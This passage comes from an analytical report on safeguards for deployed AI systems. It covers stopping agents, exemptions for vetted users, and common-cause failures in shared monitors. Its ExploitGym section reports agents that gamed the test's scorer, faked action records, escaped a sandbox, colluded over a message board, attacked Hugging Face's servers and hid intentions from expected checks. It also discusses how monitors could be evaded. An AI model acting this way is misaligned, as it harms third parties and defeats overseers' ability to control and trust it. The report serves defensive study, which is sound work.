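| Chat service | An incomplete answer | End the answer | The user, unless the provider suspects misuse |
| Agent on a laptop | Half-edited files and programs that are still running | Cut off model output, end the programs and list the changed files | The programmer |
| Agent with production credentials | A partial change to live data | Withdraw the credentials, then reverse or complete the change | The engineer responsible for the data |
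| Industrial controller | Equipment at an unsafe setting | Hand control to a simpler controller | The plant's operator |

If somebody stops an agent on suspicion of misconduct, the agent shouldn't clean up after itself or even finish its current step, because a misbehaving agent could use that step to do more damage. Conventional software or a person should reverse the agent's changes instead. This takes more preparation, and a company that hasn't prepared will have to choose between stopping the agent abruptly and continuing to trust it.

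Stopping an agent is less disruptive when it has its own credentials. Anthropic designed Cowork's session token so that a company's administrator can revoke it without affecting the employee's own access. If the agent used the employee's password, shutting it out would lock out the employee too, and the administrator might hesitate to do it.

Stopping an AI system may take more than one party. When a coding agent runs on a user's laptop, the developer can cut off the model's output, but programs the agent has already started will keep running. The user can end those programs but may not know that the developer's monitor has raised an alarm. When the developer cuts off the model, it should therefore also send a stop signal to the software on the laptop, which can end the programs even if the user is away.

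If these procedures are tailored to each deployment, a team that dislikes interruptions can claim that its agent's work is too delicate to stop abruptly and ask for a long handover every time. Companies could require the team to show in a drill that an abrupt stop would do damage and that its slower procedure works. They could also set a time limit, after which the model loses access even if the handover hasn't finished. A time limit would be wrong for the chemical plant if nothing else could control the valve, but the plant shouldn't depend on the agent that much.

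### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't stop copies of it, because nobody can recall them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason in July 2025 for postponing the company's open model indefinitely, as quoted in *Techcrunch*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr. He wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. It was the second delay that summer.

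The developer of an open-weight model therefore has its last chance to intervene when it decides whether to release the weights. A hospital and a criminal group would download the same file, so the developer has to weigh both uses in advance and make one choice for everyone. If it served the model from its own computers instead, it could close the criminals' account and leave the hospital's open.

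The organisation that runs a copy of a model can still stop it. A hospital could build a smaller version of Control Room by sending every request through one inference engine that checks for authorisation. It might prefer this arrangement because no outside company could cut off the model during a clinical task. But the hospital would have to provide the monitoring and the staff to act on it, whereas the developer of a hosted model can supply part of this.

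A stop mechanism that the operator controls is useful against a malfunctioning model or a careless employee. It doesn't stop an operator who intends harm, because that operator can remove it. Outsiders can then intervene only by cutting off resources the system depends on. A cloud company can shut down the rented machines, and a bank can block an account an agent is using for fraud. If the operator owns the machines, the bank can still block the account, but the model will keep running.

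## What happens when some users or settings get weaker safeguards?

Developers that host their own models sometimes remove safeguards for particular users or settings, usually because the safeguards would interfere with a test or block legitimate work. OpenAI was running a test with safeguards removed in July 2026 when its models broke into Hugging Face.

### The test behind the Hugging Face incident

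ExploitGym is a test with 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a known software flaw and must build a working attack, then retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI (2026) wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it tested them with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that normally stop them from pursuing high-risk hacking. It relied on a sandbox without direct internet access to keep the attacks inside the test.

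Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used about 1,300 records of AI agents' reasoning and actions to reconstruct what the agents did when a sandbox failed to contain them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Most of them seem to have been trying to find out how ExploitGym scored its tasks so that they could cheat.

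The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

### An exemption wider than its reason

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists safeguards that the company's public products have but this test lacked. Besides the classifiers, they include the standing instructions that steer a product's behaviour and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. OpenAI also did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning.

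OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, which would have blocked the test itself. That reason does not apply to monitors that only alert staff, since they leave the agent free to work and need not change its score. The monitors were missing because OpenAI had separately decided, as described earlier, to concentrate them on work it considered riskier. Each decision may have looked acceptable on its own, but together they left OpenAI relying almost entirely on the sandbox.

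The test was also riskier than ordinary use because some agents had impossible tasks and plenty of time, which left them little to try except cheating. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there.

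OpenAI staff did get warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's own alert about the later activity came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

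OpenAI has not fully explained why staff let the June run continue. Hacking may look normal in a hacking test, so people discount signs that would alarm them elsewhere. METR (2026) describes something similar in its own work. Somebody made heavy illicit use of one of its keys for accessing models, and METR didn't notice, partly because its staff often run very large tests and are used to strange errors. METR was also not paying for the usage, so it didn't get the warning that most customers get from their bill, and there was no natural ceiling on spending. Nobody could set a limit on that kind of key either.

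### Would the usual safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI tried some of the missing safeguards afterwards. Giving the models ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. In preliminary experiments, the model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record OpenAI tested. In the replay described earlier, OpenAI's newer monitors also raised the alarm well before the break-in.

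These results make it hard to argue that the extra safeguards were pointless, though they come from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked, but they thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

Even a hundredfold improvement might not have been enough. If it had cut the number of agents on the message board by the same factor, about 12 would still have joined. They would have had less help and might have achieved much less, but one that found a way out could have told the other 11. With tens of thousands of agents running, OpenAI needed a way to notice the first few that misbehaved.

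### Why some tests need reduced refusals

Some tests should omit some safeguards, because a model that refuses a task gets a low score whether or not it could have done it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95%.

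The first figure shows a lot about Sol's refusals but very little about what an attacker could do after getting past them. If the developer saw only that figure, it might choose weaker safeguards for the public product than the model needs. So a test with reduced refusals can make later deployments safer, provided that the test itself is safe.

For each safeguard, the developer has to ask whether it would distort the measurement. If it would, something else has to provide the protection. For a test like ExploitGym, the answers might be:

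| Safeguard | In the July test | Would it distort the result? | How to keep or replace the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | Off | Yes, because hacking is the task | Let them record requests without blocking them |
| Instructions from the public product | A simpler, generic prompt | Perhaps, if they make the model too cautious about the task | State plainly which systems are off limits |
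| Review of risky actions | Off | Only if the reviewer objects to attacks on the intended target | Block actions that reach anything else |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Off | Probably not, if only staff see the alerts | Run it throughout the test |
| Sandbox | On, but it failed | No | Add separate barriers around the machine and the network |

A written rule is not enough by itself. ExploitGym instructed agents to use only one specific flaw, but the agents spent enormous effort getting around that rule.

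Containment needs the most strengthening, because a model with reduced refusals is more likely to attempt something harmful. OpenAI now runs high-risk code from its models behind layered barriers like those described earlier. It is also restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach, so that these don't give agents an easier way to escape. All of its research gets a higher baseline of protection, and riskier work gets additional safeguards. This is the version of the baseline design in which tailoring only adds protection, and it would have ruled out the July arrangement.

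The developer can also limit how much could go wrong by starting with a few agents and short runs, and extending them only if the agents stay within bounds. Staff should agree beforehand which events will end a run, because they may be tempted to delay stopping an expensive test once it is under way. OpenAI is changing its training so that models get credit for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

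Tests like this are still possible under stricter conditions. By August, OpenAI was running a new version of ExploitGym in hardened, isolated environments, with strict monitoring for misbehaviour. OpenAI used that version to compare its cybersecurity models, so it evidently thought the scores would still be useful.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often test versions of a model without the public guardrails. A malicious employee or an outsider who broke in could also misuse such a version. A better sandbox for the test does little to prevent this if the same model is available elsewhere in the company, so access to the model itself has to be limited too. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its researchers from using it.

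### What strict safeguards cost the defenders

OpenAI's missing safeguards harmed Hugging Face, and other safeguards that were working as intended then hindered its investigation of the break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading models through commercial APIs. This required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

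Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

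Wijk and colleagues had the same trouble when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the incident for OpenAI. The cyber classifiers hindered their analysis until OpenAI gave the team a version of the model without them, which they describe as crucial for their work.

In both cases, it was hard to tell the purpose of the request from its content. An attack command looks much the same in a forensic log as in a plan, so a better classifier might help only a little. Information about the user could help more. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack, when the most urgent analysis was over. Exceptions for defenders are much more useful if they are in place before an attack.

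### OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity

OpenAI already had such a programme in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The public got the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got fewer refusals for work such as analysing malicious software or checking that a repair had fixed a flaw, but OpenAI still blocked them from using the model to steal credentials, deploy malicious software or attack other people's systems. A small group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model, for jobs such as authorised attacks on a client's systems.

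The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. It has two levels of trusted access, called Blue and Red. By the end of November, OpenAI offered these combinations:

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any user with access to the model | Approved adults and organisations | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions |
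| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

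The same approval therefore gives users less extra freedom on newer, stronger models. A researcher with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. This seems sensible, since a check that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a model that could do more damage.

Reduced refusals are off by default, even for approved customers. An administrator must first enable them for particular people or projects, and the user must then turn them on for each request. Customers can't pass the access on to their own users or build it into a public product. These rules help limit the exception to the work that justified it, so an employee who uses the same account to write a report gets the standard safeguards.

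In this programme, Blue removes filters around the model, while the specialised models are trained differently. On the set of advanced requests mentioned above, removing the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol raised its completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, because nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training. The set contained only advanced attacks, so Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work. There is good reason to restrict the specialised models more tightly, because OpenAI can switch a filter back on for the next request, but a model trained to refuse less stays permissive wherever it runs.

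The remaining safeguards mostly concern the user. OpenAI verifies customers' identities, monitors their use and has them make legal statements about it. Since September, individuals have needed a hardware security key to log in, because a thief who took over a vetted account would also get fewer refusals.

These checks do little about a model that goes beyond its instructions. An honest security researcher could give an agent a legitimate task and the agent could still attack somebody else's servers, as happened to OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks of both misuse and misalignment. In August, it strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to have a second model review risky actions and advised them to work in sandboxes isolated from the open internet and sensitive live systems. What OpenAI found when it applied that review to the July incident is a strong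 case for making the review compulsory, at least for agents that can reach outside a sandbox.

Vetting also changes the right threshold for a monitor. Suppose vetting makes malicious requests 100 times rarer, while the extra capabilities make a missed attack ten times as harmful. Under the rule derived earlier, the monitor would need evidence about ten times as strong to block a request, so it could interrupt defenders less often. But if somebody steals the account, the assumption that malicious requests are rare no longer holds, and the threshold is far too lenient. The monitor should therefore return to the stricter threshold after a login from an unfamiliar place or a sudden change in the kind of work.

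### Anthropic's vetted customers

Anthropic made its exception by restricting a whole model. It did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a group it set up to find and repair such flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

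Anthropic monitored these users with probes but did not block them, so an exchange continued even when a probe raised an alarm. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for the model, describes three kinds of activity that the probes look for. The first is work with almost no harmless purpose, such as writing a computer worm. The second is work that is sometimes legitimate but could do great harm, such as developing an attack. The third is common security work with some potential for harm, such as searching for flaws.

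This arrangement avoids Hugging Face's problem, because no classifier can lock a defender out in an emergency. It depends on somebody acting on the alarms afterwards. That may be enough to find a customer who misuses the model over several weeks, but it can't stop a single harmful answer.

Anthropic has since released later versions in two forms. It describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to trusted partners. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests. These blocks affect the public but not vetted users.

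By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for the current version of Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, and it is preparing a system to monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers with existing agreements of this kind can keep them.

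So some customers are exempt from both blocking and record-keeping. Each exemption has a reasonable purpose. A security firm may need Mythos to study attacks, and its clients may forbid it from leaving their data with a supplier. But the case for not blocking vetted users is much stronger if Anthropic can review what they did.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's safety checks for customers whose data it doesn't retain used to judge each interaction separately, so they could miss a harmful sequence of harmless-looking requests. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which strengthens the checks across interactions without ending its promise to keep no data. Approved GPT-6 Cyber customers that use zero retention now have to set it up. This is a better way to combine exceptions, because customers get a second exception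 only with a replacement for the lost protection.

Vetting disadvantages everyone outside the approved group. Large companies were among the first to get Mythos Preview, but small firms and volunteer projects also run software that attackers target. Anthropic argues for giving some defenders a head start because the advantage will not last. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Project members can use the time to repair widely used software, which protects people who never get access. If they repair only their own systems, the people left out will be worse off when such models spread.

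### Exceptions for governments

Governments can apply for Daybreak through a separate route. They can also take away exceptions a developer has granted. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations after the government approved. A defender that relies on special access therefore needs a fallback, for much the same reason that Hugging Face recommends having one's own model.

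Military customers may want a different kind of exception, one that lifts limits on what a model can be used for. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such limits in 2026, when Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified use of its models.

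A fixed limit makes most sense where the developer knows that its model is unreliable, or where the customer is powerful enough to harm people who have no say in the contract. A limit that such a customer can negotiate away does not protect those people. One argument against a fixed limit is that a government, unlike a private supplier, answers to courts and legislators for how it uses force. It may also be dangerous for an army to depend on a tool whose maker can forbid a use in the middle of a conflict.

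Either kind of agreement is hard to enforce without monitoring. In classified work, few of the developer's staff may be allowed to see what the model is doing, so a limit that exists only in the contract depends largely on the customer's own supervision. A technical limit could work if the customer can't change it, but a single request often doesn't contain enough information to distinguish lawful intelligence work from mass surveillance.

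### The least protected route

Protection can also depend on how customers access the same model. For example, approved Daybreak customers can reduce refusals from GPT-6.1 Terra in one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, but another interface always applies the standard safeguards. That difference is deliberate and harmless because everyone starts with the stricter version. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring of tool use, described earlier, is more worrying because any customer who can use both interfaces can choose the one with less monitoring.

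A service's average miss rate can understate the risk from its weakest outlet. Suppose 90% of a service's traffic goes through outlets that miss 1% of attacks, and the other 10% goes through an outlet that misses 30%. If attackers used the outlets in the same proportions as everyone else, the service would miss 3.9% of attacks. Once they learn which outlet is weakest, they will all use it, and the service will miss 30%. Improving the stronger outlets would then not reduce the miss rate until the developer fixed the weak one or restricted who could use it.

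Safeguards that block too much legitimate work can also push well-intentioned users towards settings with less protection. When hosted models refused its requests, for example, Hugging Face moved to an open-weight model, which no developer was monitoring. This risk is another argument for well-run exceptions.

A model may behave differently depending on which checks it expects, even though it usually can't choose where it runs. The agents in the July incident believed that ExploitGym's scorer would read the record of their actions. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with that record, and about 7% faked some entries in small tests. They took far less care with their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

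The agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found the answer, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. They tried to deceive the check they expected, but were open about their plans where they expected none. That openness is a large part of why monitoring their reasoning looks so effective in hindsight. A model that knew about those monitors might hide its plans in monitored settings and act on them elsewhere.

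Developers can make differences in safeguards harder for a model to exploit. If a monitor works silently, its presence or absence need not reveal the setting to the model. Developers can also test models in the least protected setting they intend to allow, inside stronger containment than the real deployment will have. Good behaviour with every safeguard on is weak evidence of how a model will behave in that setting, since an OpenAI experiment found a hundredfold difference when only the instructions and surrounding software changed.

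## Is one shared safeguard more reliable than several separate ones?

If a developer puts the same safeguard around every deployment, attackers can't find one with a weaker safeguard. But a single defect in it can expose every deployment at once. Which arrangement is safer depends on how much more reliable the shared safeguard is and how much worse it is for many deployments to fail together than one at a time.

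### Why shared safeguards tend to be better made

The more deployments use a safeguard, the sooner somebody finds its defects. Suppose a deployment has a 5% chance each month of finding a particular defect. If no other deployment uses the safeguard, finding the defect will take 20 months on average. If ten deployments use it, the chance that at least one finds the defect in a given month is about 40%. The average wait falls to two and a half months, and one repair then protects all ten.

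Anthropic's experience with its three Claude products supports this argument. The standard isolation tools it uses, including its virtual machine software, have been dependable. Its most consequential failure involved a network filter it had written itself for Cowork, which let data leave through an approved destination even though the virtual machine worked as intended. Anthropic concludes that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". It had focused its review of claude.ai on the newer parts around the standard tools, because those tools had withstood well-funded attackers since long before AI agents existed.

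The comparison is a little unfair because the filter's task was harder. A standard tool can isolate a program from the rest of the computer, but it probably couldn't have decided which requests to Anthropic's own service were legitimate. Anthropic fixed the problem by writing another component. Some custom parts are unavoidable, so it makes sense to keep them small and test them most thoroughly.

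Popular software also gets fixes from outsiders. Every product built on gVisor, including claude.ai, can use the fixes OpenAI contributed for flaws it found by attacking the barriers it uses in training. But if criminals had found those flaws first, they could have tried to exploit them in all of those products.

### Ten deployments and one defect

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail at once because they share a defect or dependency.

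Suppose a company has ten deployments. It could protect them with one shared safeguard that has a 2% chance a year of a serious defect, which would leave all ten unprotected. Or it could build a separate safeguard for each deployment. These would get less testing, so suppose each has a 4% chance a year of a serious defect, and assume for now that they fail independently.

| | One shared safeguard | Ten separate safeguards |
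|---|---|---|
| Average number of deployments that fail each year | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 2% | About 34% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 2% | About 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| Expected harm, if harm is the square of the number that fail | 2 | 0.54 |

The shared safeguard halves the average number of failures, and the company would have a failure somewhere about one year in 50 instead of one in three. If harm simply adds up across deployments, the shared safeguard is better.

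The ranking reverses if harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures at once are 100 times as harmful as one. The shared safeguard then has an expected harm of 2% of 100, or 2. For the separate safeguards, expected harm is the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its average, or 10 × 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.4², which is about 0.54. The shared safeguard would have a lower expected harm only if its yearly chance of a defect were below 0.54%, less than a seventh of the 4% chance for each separate one.

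Squaring is only one possible assumption. If harm grows as some other power of the number of failures, the two designs do equally well when ten simultaneous failures are about 22 times as harmful as one. Real harm could grow faster than that where deployments back each other up. If one hospital's systems fail, other hospitals can take its patients, but they can't if theirs fail on the same day. If ten unrelated chat services each give a few harmful answers, the total harm is probably about ten times that from one service.

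### How independent are separate safeguards?

The 1 in 10¹⁴ figure comes from multiplying 4% by itself ten times. Multiplying this way is valid only if a defect in one safeguard doesn't make defects in the others more likely. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify this assumption for software that has to fail extremely rarely. They also consider the other arguments for it too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

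*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of engineering lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides a common-cause failure into a root cause, which is the underlying fault, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that fault. Coupling factors include shared software, staff, procedures or location. If ten teams each built a monitor from the same language model, tested it on the same published attacks and ran it on the same cloud service, the ten monitors would share at least three coupling factors.

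The usual way to allow for common-cause failures is the beta factor, β, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause. If a component's total failure rate is λ, failures common to all the components occur at a rate of βλ, and independent failures occur at a rate of (1 − β)λ.

With β at 10%, each separate safeguard in the example has a 0.4% yearly chance of a common-cause failure. In the model, such a failure affects every component, so all ten safeguards fail together about once in 250 years, which was practically impossible under the independence assumption. Under the squaring rule, expected harm rises from 0.54 to about 0.87, still less than half the figure for the shared safeguard. The separate safeguards have higher expected harm than the shared one only if β exceeds about 43%.

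A realistic value of β is hard to find. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety equipment, gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the units that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of the checklist's questions are ambiguous and its scores seem arbitrary. These ranges also may not apply to AI monitors, because ten AI monitors may have much more in common than ten pressure sensors.

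But the model can be too pessimistic, because a shared cause often disables only some of the components. A later method allows for this by multiplying the simple model's chance that all components fail by 0.15 for a group of six. In the example, this would put the chance that all ten safeguards fail below 0.06% a year.

### Programs that different people wrote

The best-known evidence about separately built software comes from research on N-version programming. In this method, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

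Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

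Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right results in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as there would have been if the programs had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

About a fifth of individual failures coincided with a failure of another program, which is well above the checklist's range for β. But in nine out of ten shared cases, only two to four programs failed, so assuming that a common cause always disables every program would have been far too pessimistic here.

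The programmers worked at different universities but still made some of the same mistakes. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the task were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. Ten teams building monitors for the same kinds of harm would probably also find the same cases difficult.

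Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they had warned that the result might not apply to other programs, and said that N-version programming could still be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, and its findings support both the result and the caution. The agents received the same specification, in 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake, calculating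 the wrong kind of circle around three points, appeared in programs from several agents and in all three programming languages.

Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues also found that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, but 10,296 of those included at least two of the 27 programs that never failed on their own, so correct answers always had a majority. The clearest benefit was protection from an unusually bad program. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group only 419 times. Many of the programs shared the mistake that caused those 419 failures, so voting could not prevent them.

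### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

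The benefit of combining models depended much more on the choice of models than on the programming language or prompt style. A company that wants a second opinion from a monitor should therefore probably use a different model, because giving the same one new instructions may change little. However, writing code is a different task from spotting harm, so the percentages may not apply to monitoring.

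Models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. One dataset had multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

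These figures do not measure how often two monitors would miss the same attack, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Kim and colleagues' result about judging is more directly relevant. When they used one model to mark other models' answers, it gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from its own company. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A monitor could approve an agent's harmful action for the same reason.

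Even moderate overlap in the attacks that two monitors miss removes much of the benefit of having the second. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of attacks, and either can block an action. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the second monitor misses half of the attacks that the first one misses, 5% do.

The overlap may also grow as safeguards improve. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might remove mistakes unique to one program more easily than mistakes that many programmers make. The greater agreement among accurate models fits this idea. A β estimated from early, crude monitors might therefore be too low for later ones.

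Combining different kinds of safeguard probably gives more independence than building two versions of the same kind. A sandbox can still block an action that looks innocent to a monitor. But someone still has to check how the safeguards affect each other. For example, OpenAI's logging connections helped its agents escape a supposedly sealed environment.

Two similar safeguards can still be useful if the system stops when they disagree instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. The Airbus A310 had two separate programs for its wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. Railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden turned red if two control programs disagreed. A company could similarly hold an agent's action when two monitors disagree, as long as waiting is safe. This would not catch an action that both monitors wrongly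 approve.

### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Protective software has caused some very large common-cause failures. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty configuration file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27.

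In those 78 minutes, the file reached about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. This was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes seriously disrupted hospitals and airlines. Macs and Linux computers were unaffected. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others kept crashing and restarting. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online.

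CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the software that several layers of checks missed. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the program that used it supplied only 20 values. The tests and the first rules that CrowdStrike released accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The tool that validated new rules didn't catch the mismatch either, because it assumed that all 21 values would be available.

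Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors and protects the sites from attack. One of its systems uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model relies on a file that Cloudflare updates every few minutes and sends to every machine in its network. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions filled this file with duplicate entries and pushed it over a size limit, causing the software that handles web traffic to fail.

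Most of Cloudflare's core traffic stopped, and restoring most of it took about three hours. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Spotify, Uber and Zoom among the services affected. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the bad file at first appeared only intermittently, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which led staff to suspect an attack.

The failure also spread to products that depended on the traffic software, including part of the login page for Cloudflare's customers, so those who weren't already logged in could not change their settings. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's security systems kept staff from some of the tools they needed for repairs. A central stop system such as OpenAI's Control Room needs an emergency route that doesn't depend on the systems it may have to stop.

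Cloudflare was replacing its traffic software at the time, so it was running two versions. The new version returned errors. The old one kept traffic flowing but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots also turned away many legitimate visitors. Websites on the old version that didn't use the scores had no problems. The bad file affected both versions, so having two did not prevent a common-cause failure. But the old version's failure did less damage, and engineers reduced the impact by moving two important services back to it.

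### Releasing changes in stages

A staged rollout sends a change to a small group first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. Both companies did this for new versions of their software. CrowdStrike started with its own computers, then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Cloudflare started with its employees' traffic, then customers on its free service. Neither company staged the configuration files that caused these failures, because sending them out quickly helped against attackers. Seventeen days after the November outage, another instant change at Cloudflare disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

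Releasing the updates in stages could have made the failures much smaller. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

It also changes the ten-deployment example. Suppose the company tries every update to its shared safeguard in one deployment first, and the trial reveals 90% of serious defects. Each year, there is a 1.8% chance that one deployment fails and a 0.2% chance that all ten do. Under the squaring rule, the expected harm from the shared safeguard falls from 2 to about 0.22, well below the 0.54 for ten independent safeguards. The shared safeguard has lower expected harm as long as the trial reveals more than about 74% of serious defects.

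This calculation assumes that defects arrive with updates and are easy to notice. A crash is obvious, but a monitor that stops recognising one type of attack keeps running. A company can look for such failures by planting known attacks at each stage and running the old and new monitors on the same traffic. Staging doesn't help when an attacker discovers an old flaw, because every deployment already has it.

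By May 2026, Cloudflare had introduced staged rollouts for configuration changes, with automatic checks and reversals. It says a repeat of the November fault would now reach only a small percentage of traffic. In February, while Cloudflare was still working on this, another internal change cut off some of the customers who use their own internet addresses with the company, as Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*.

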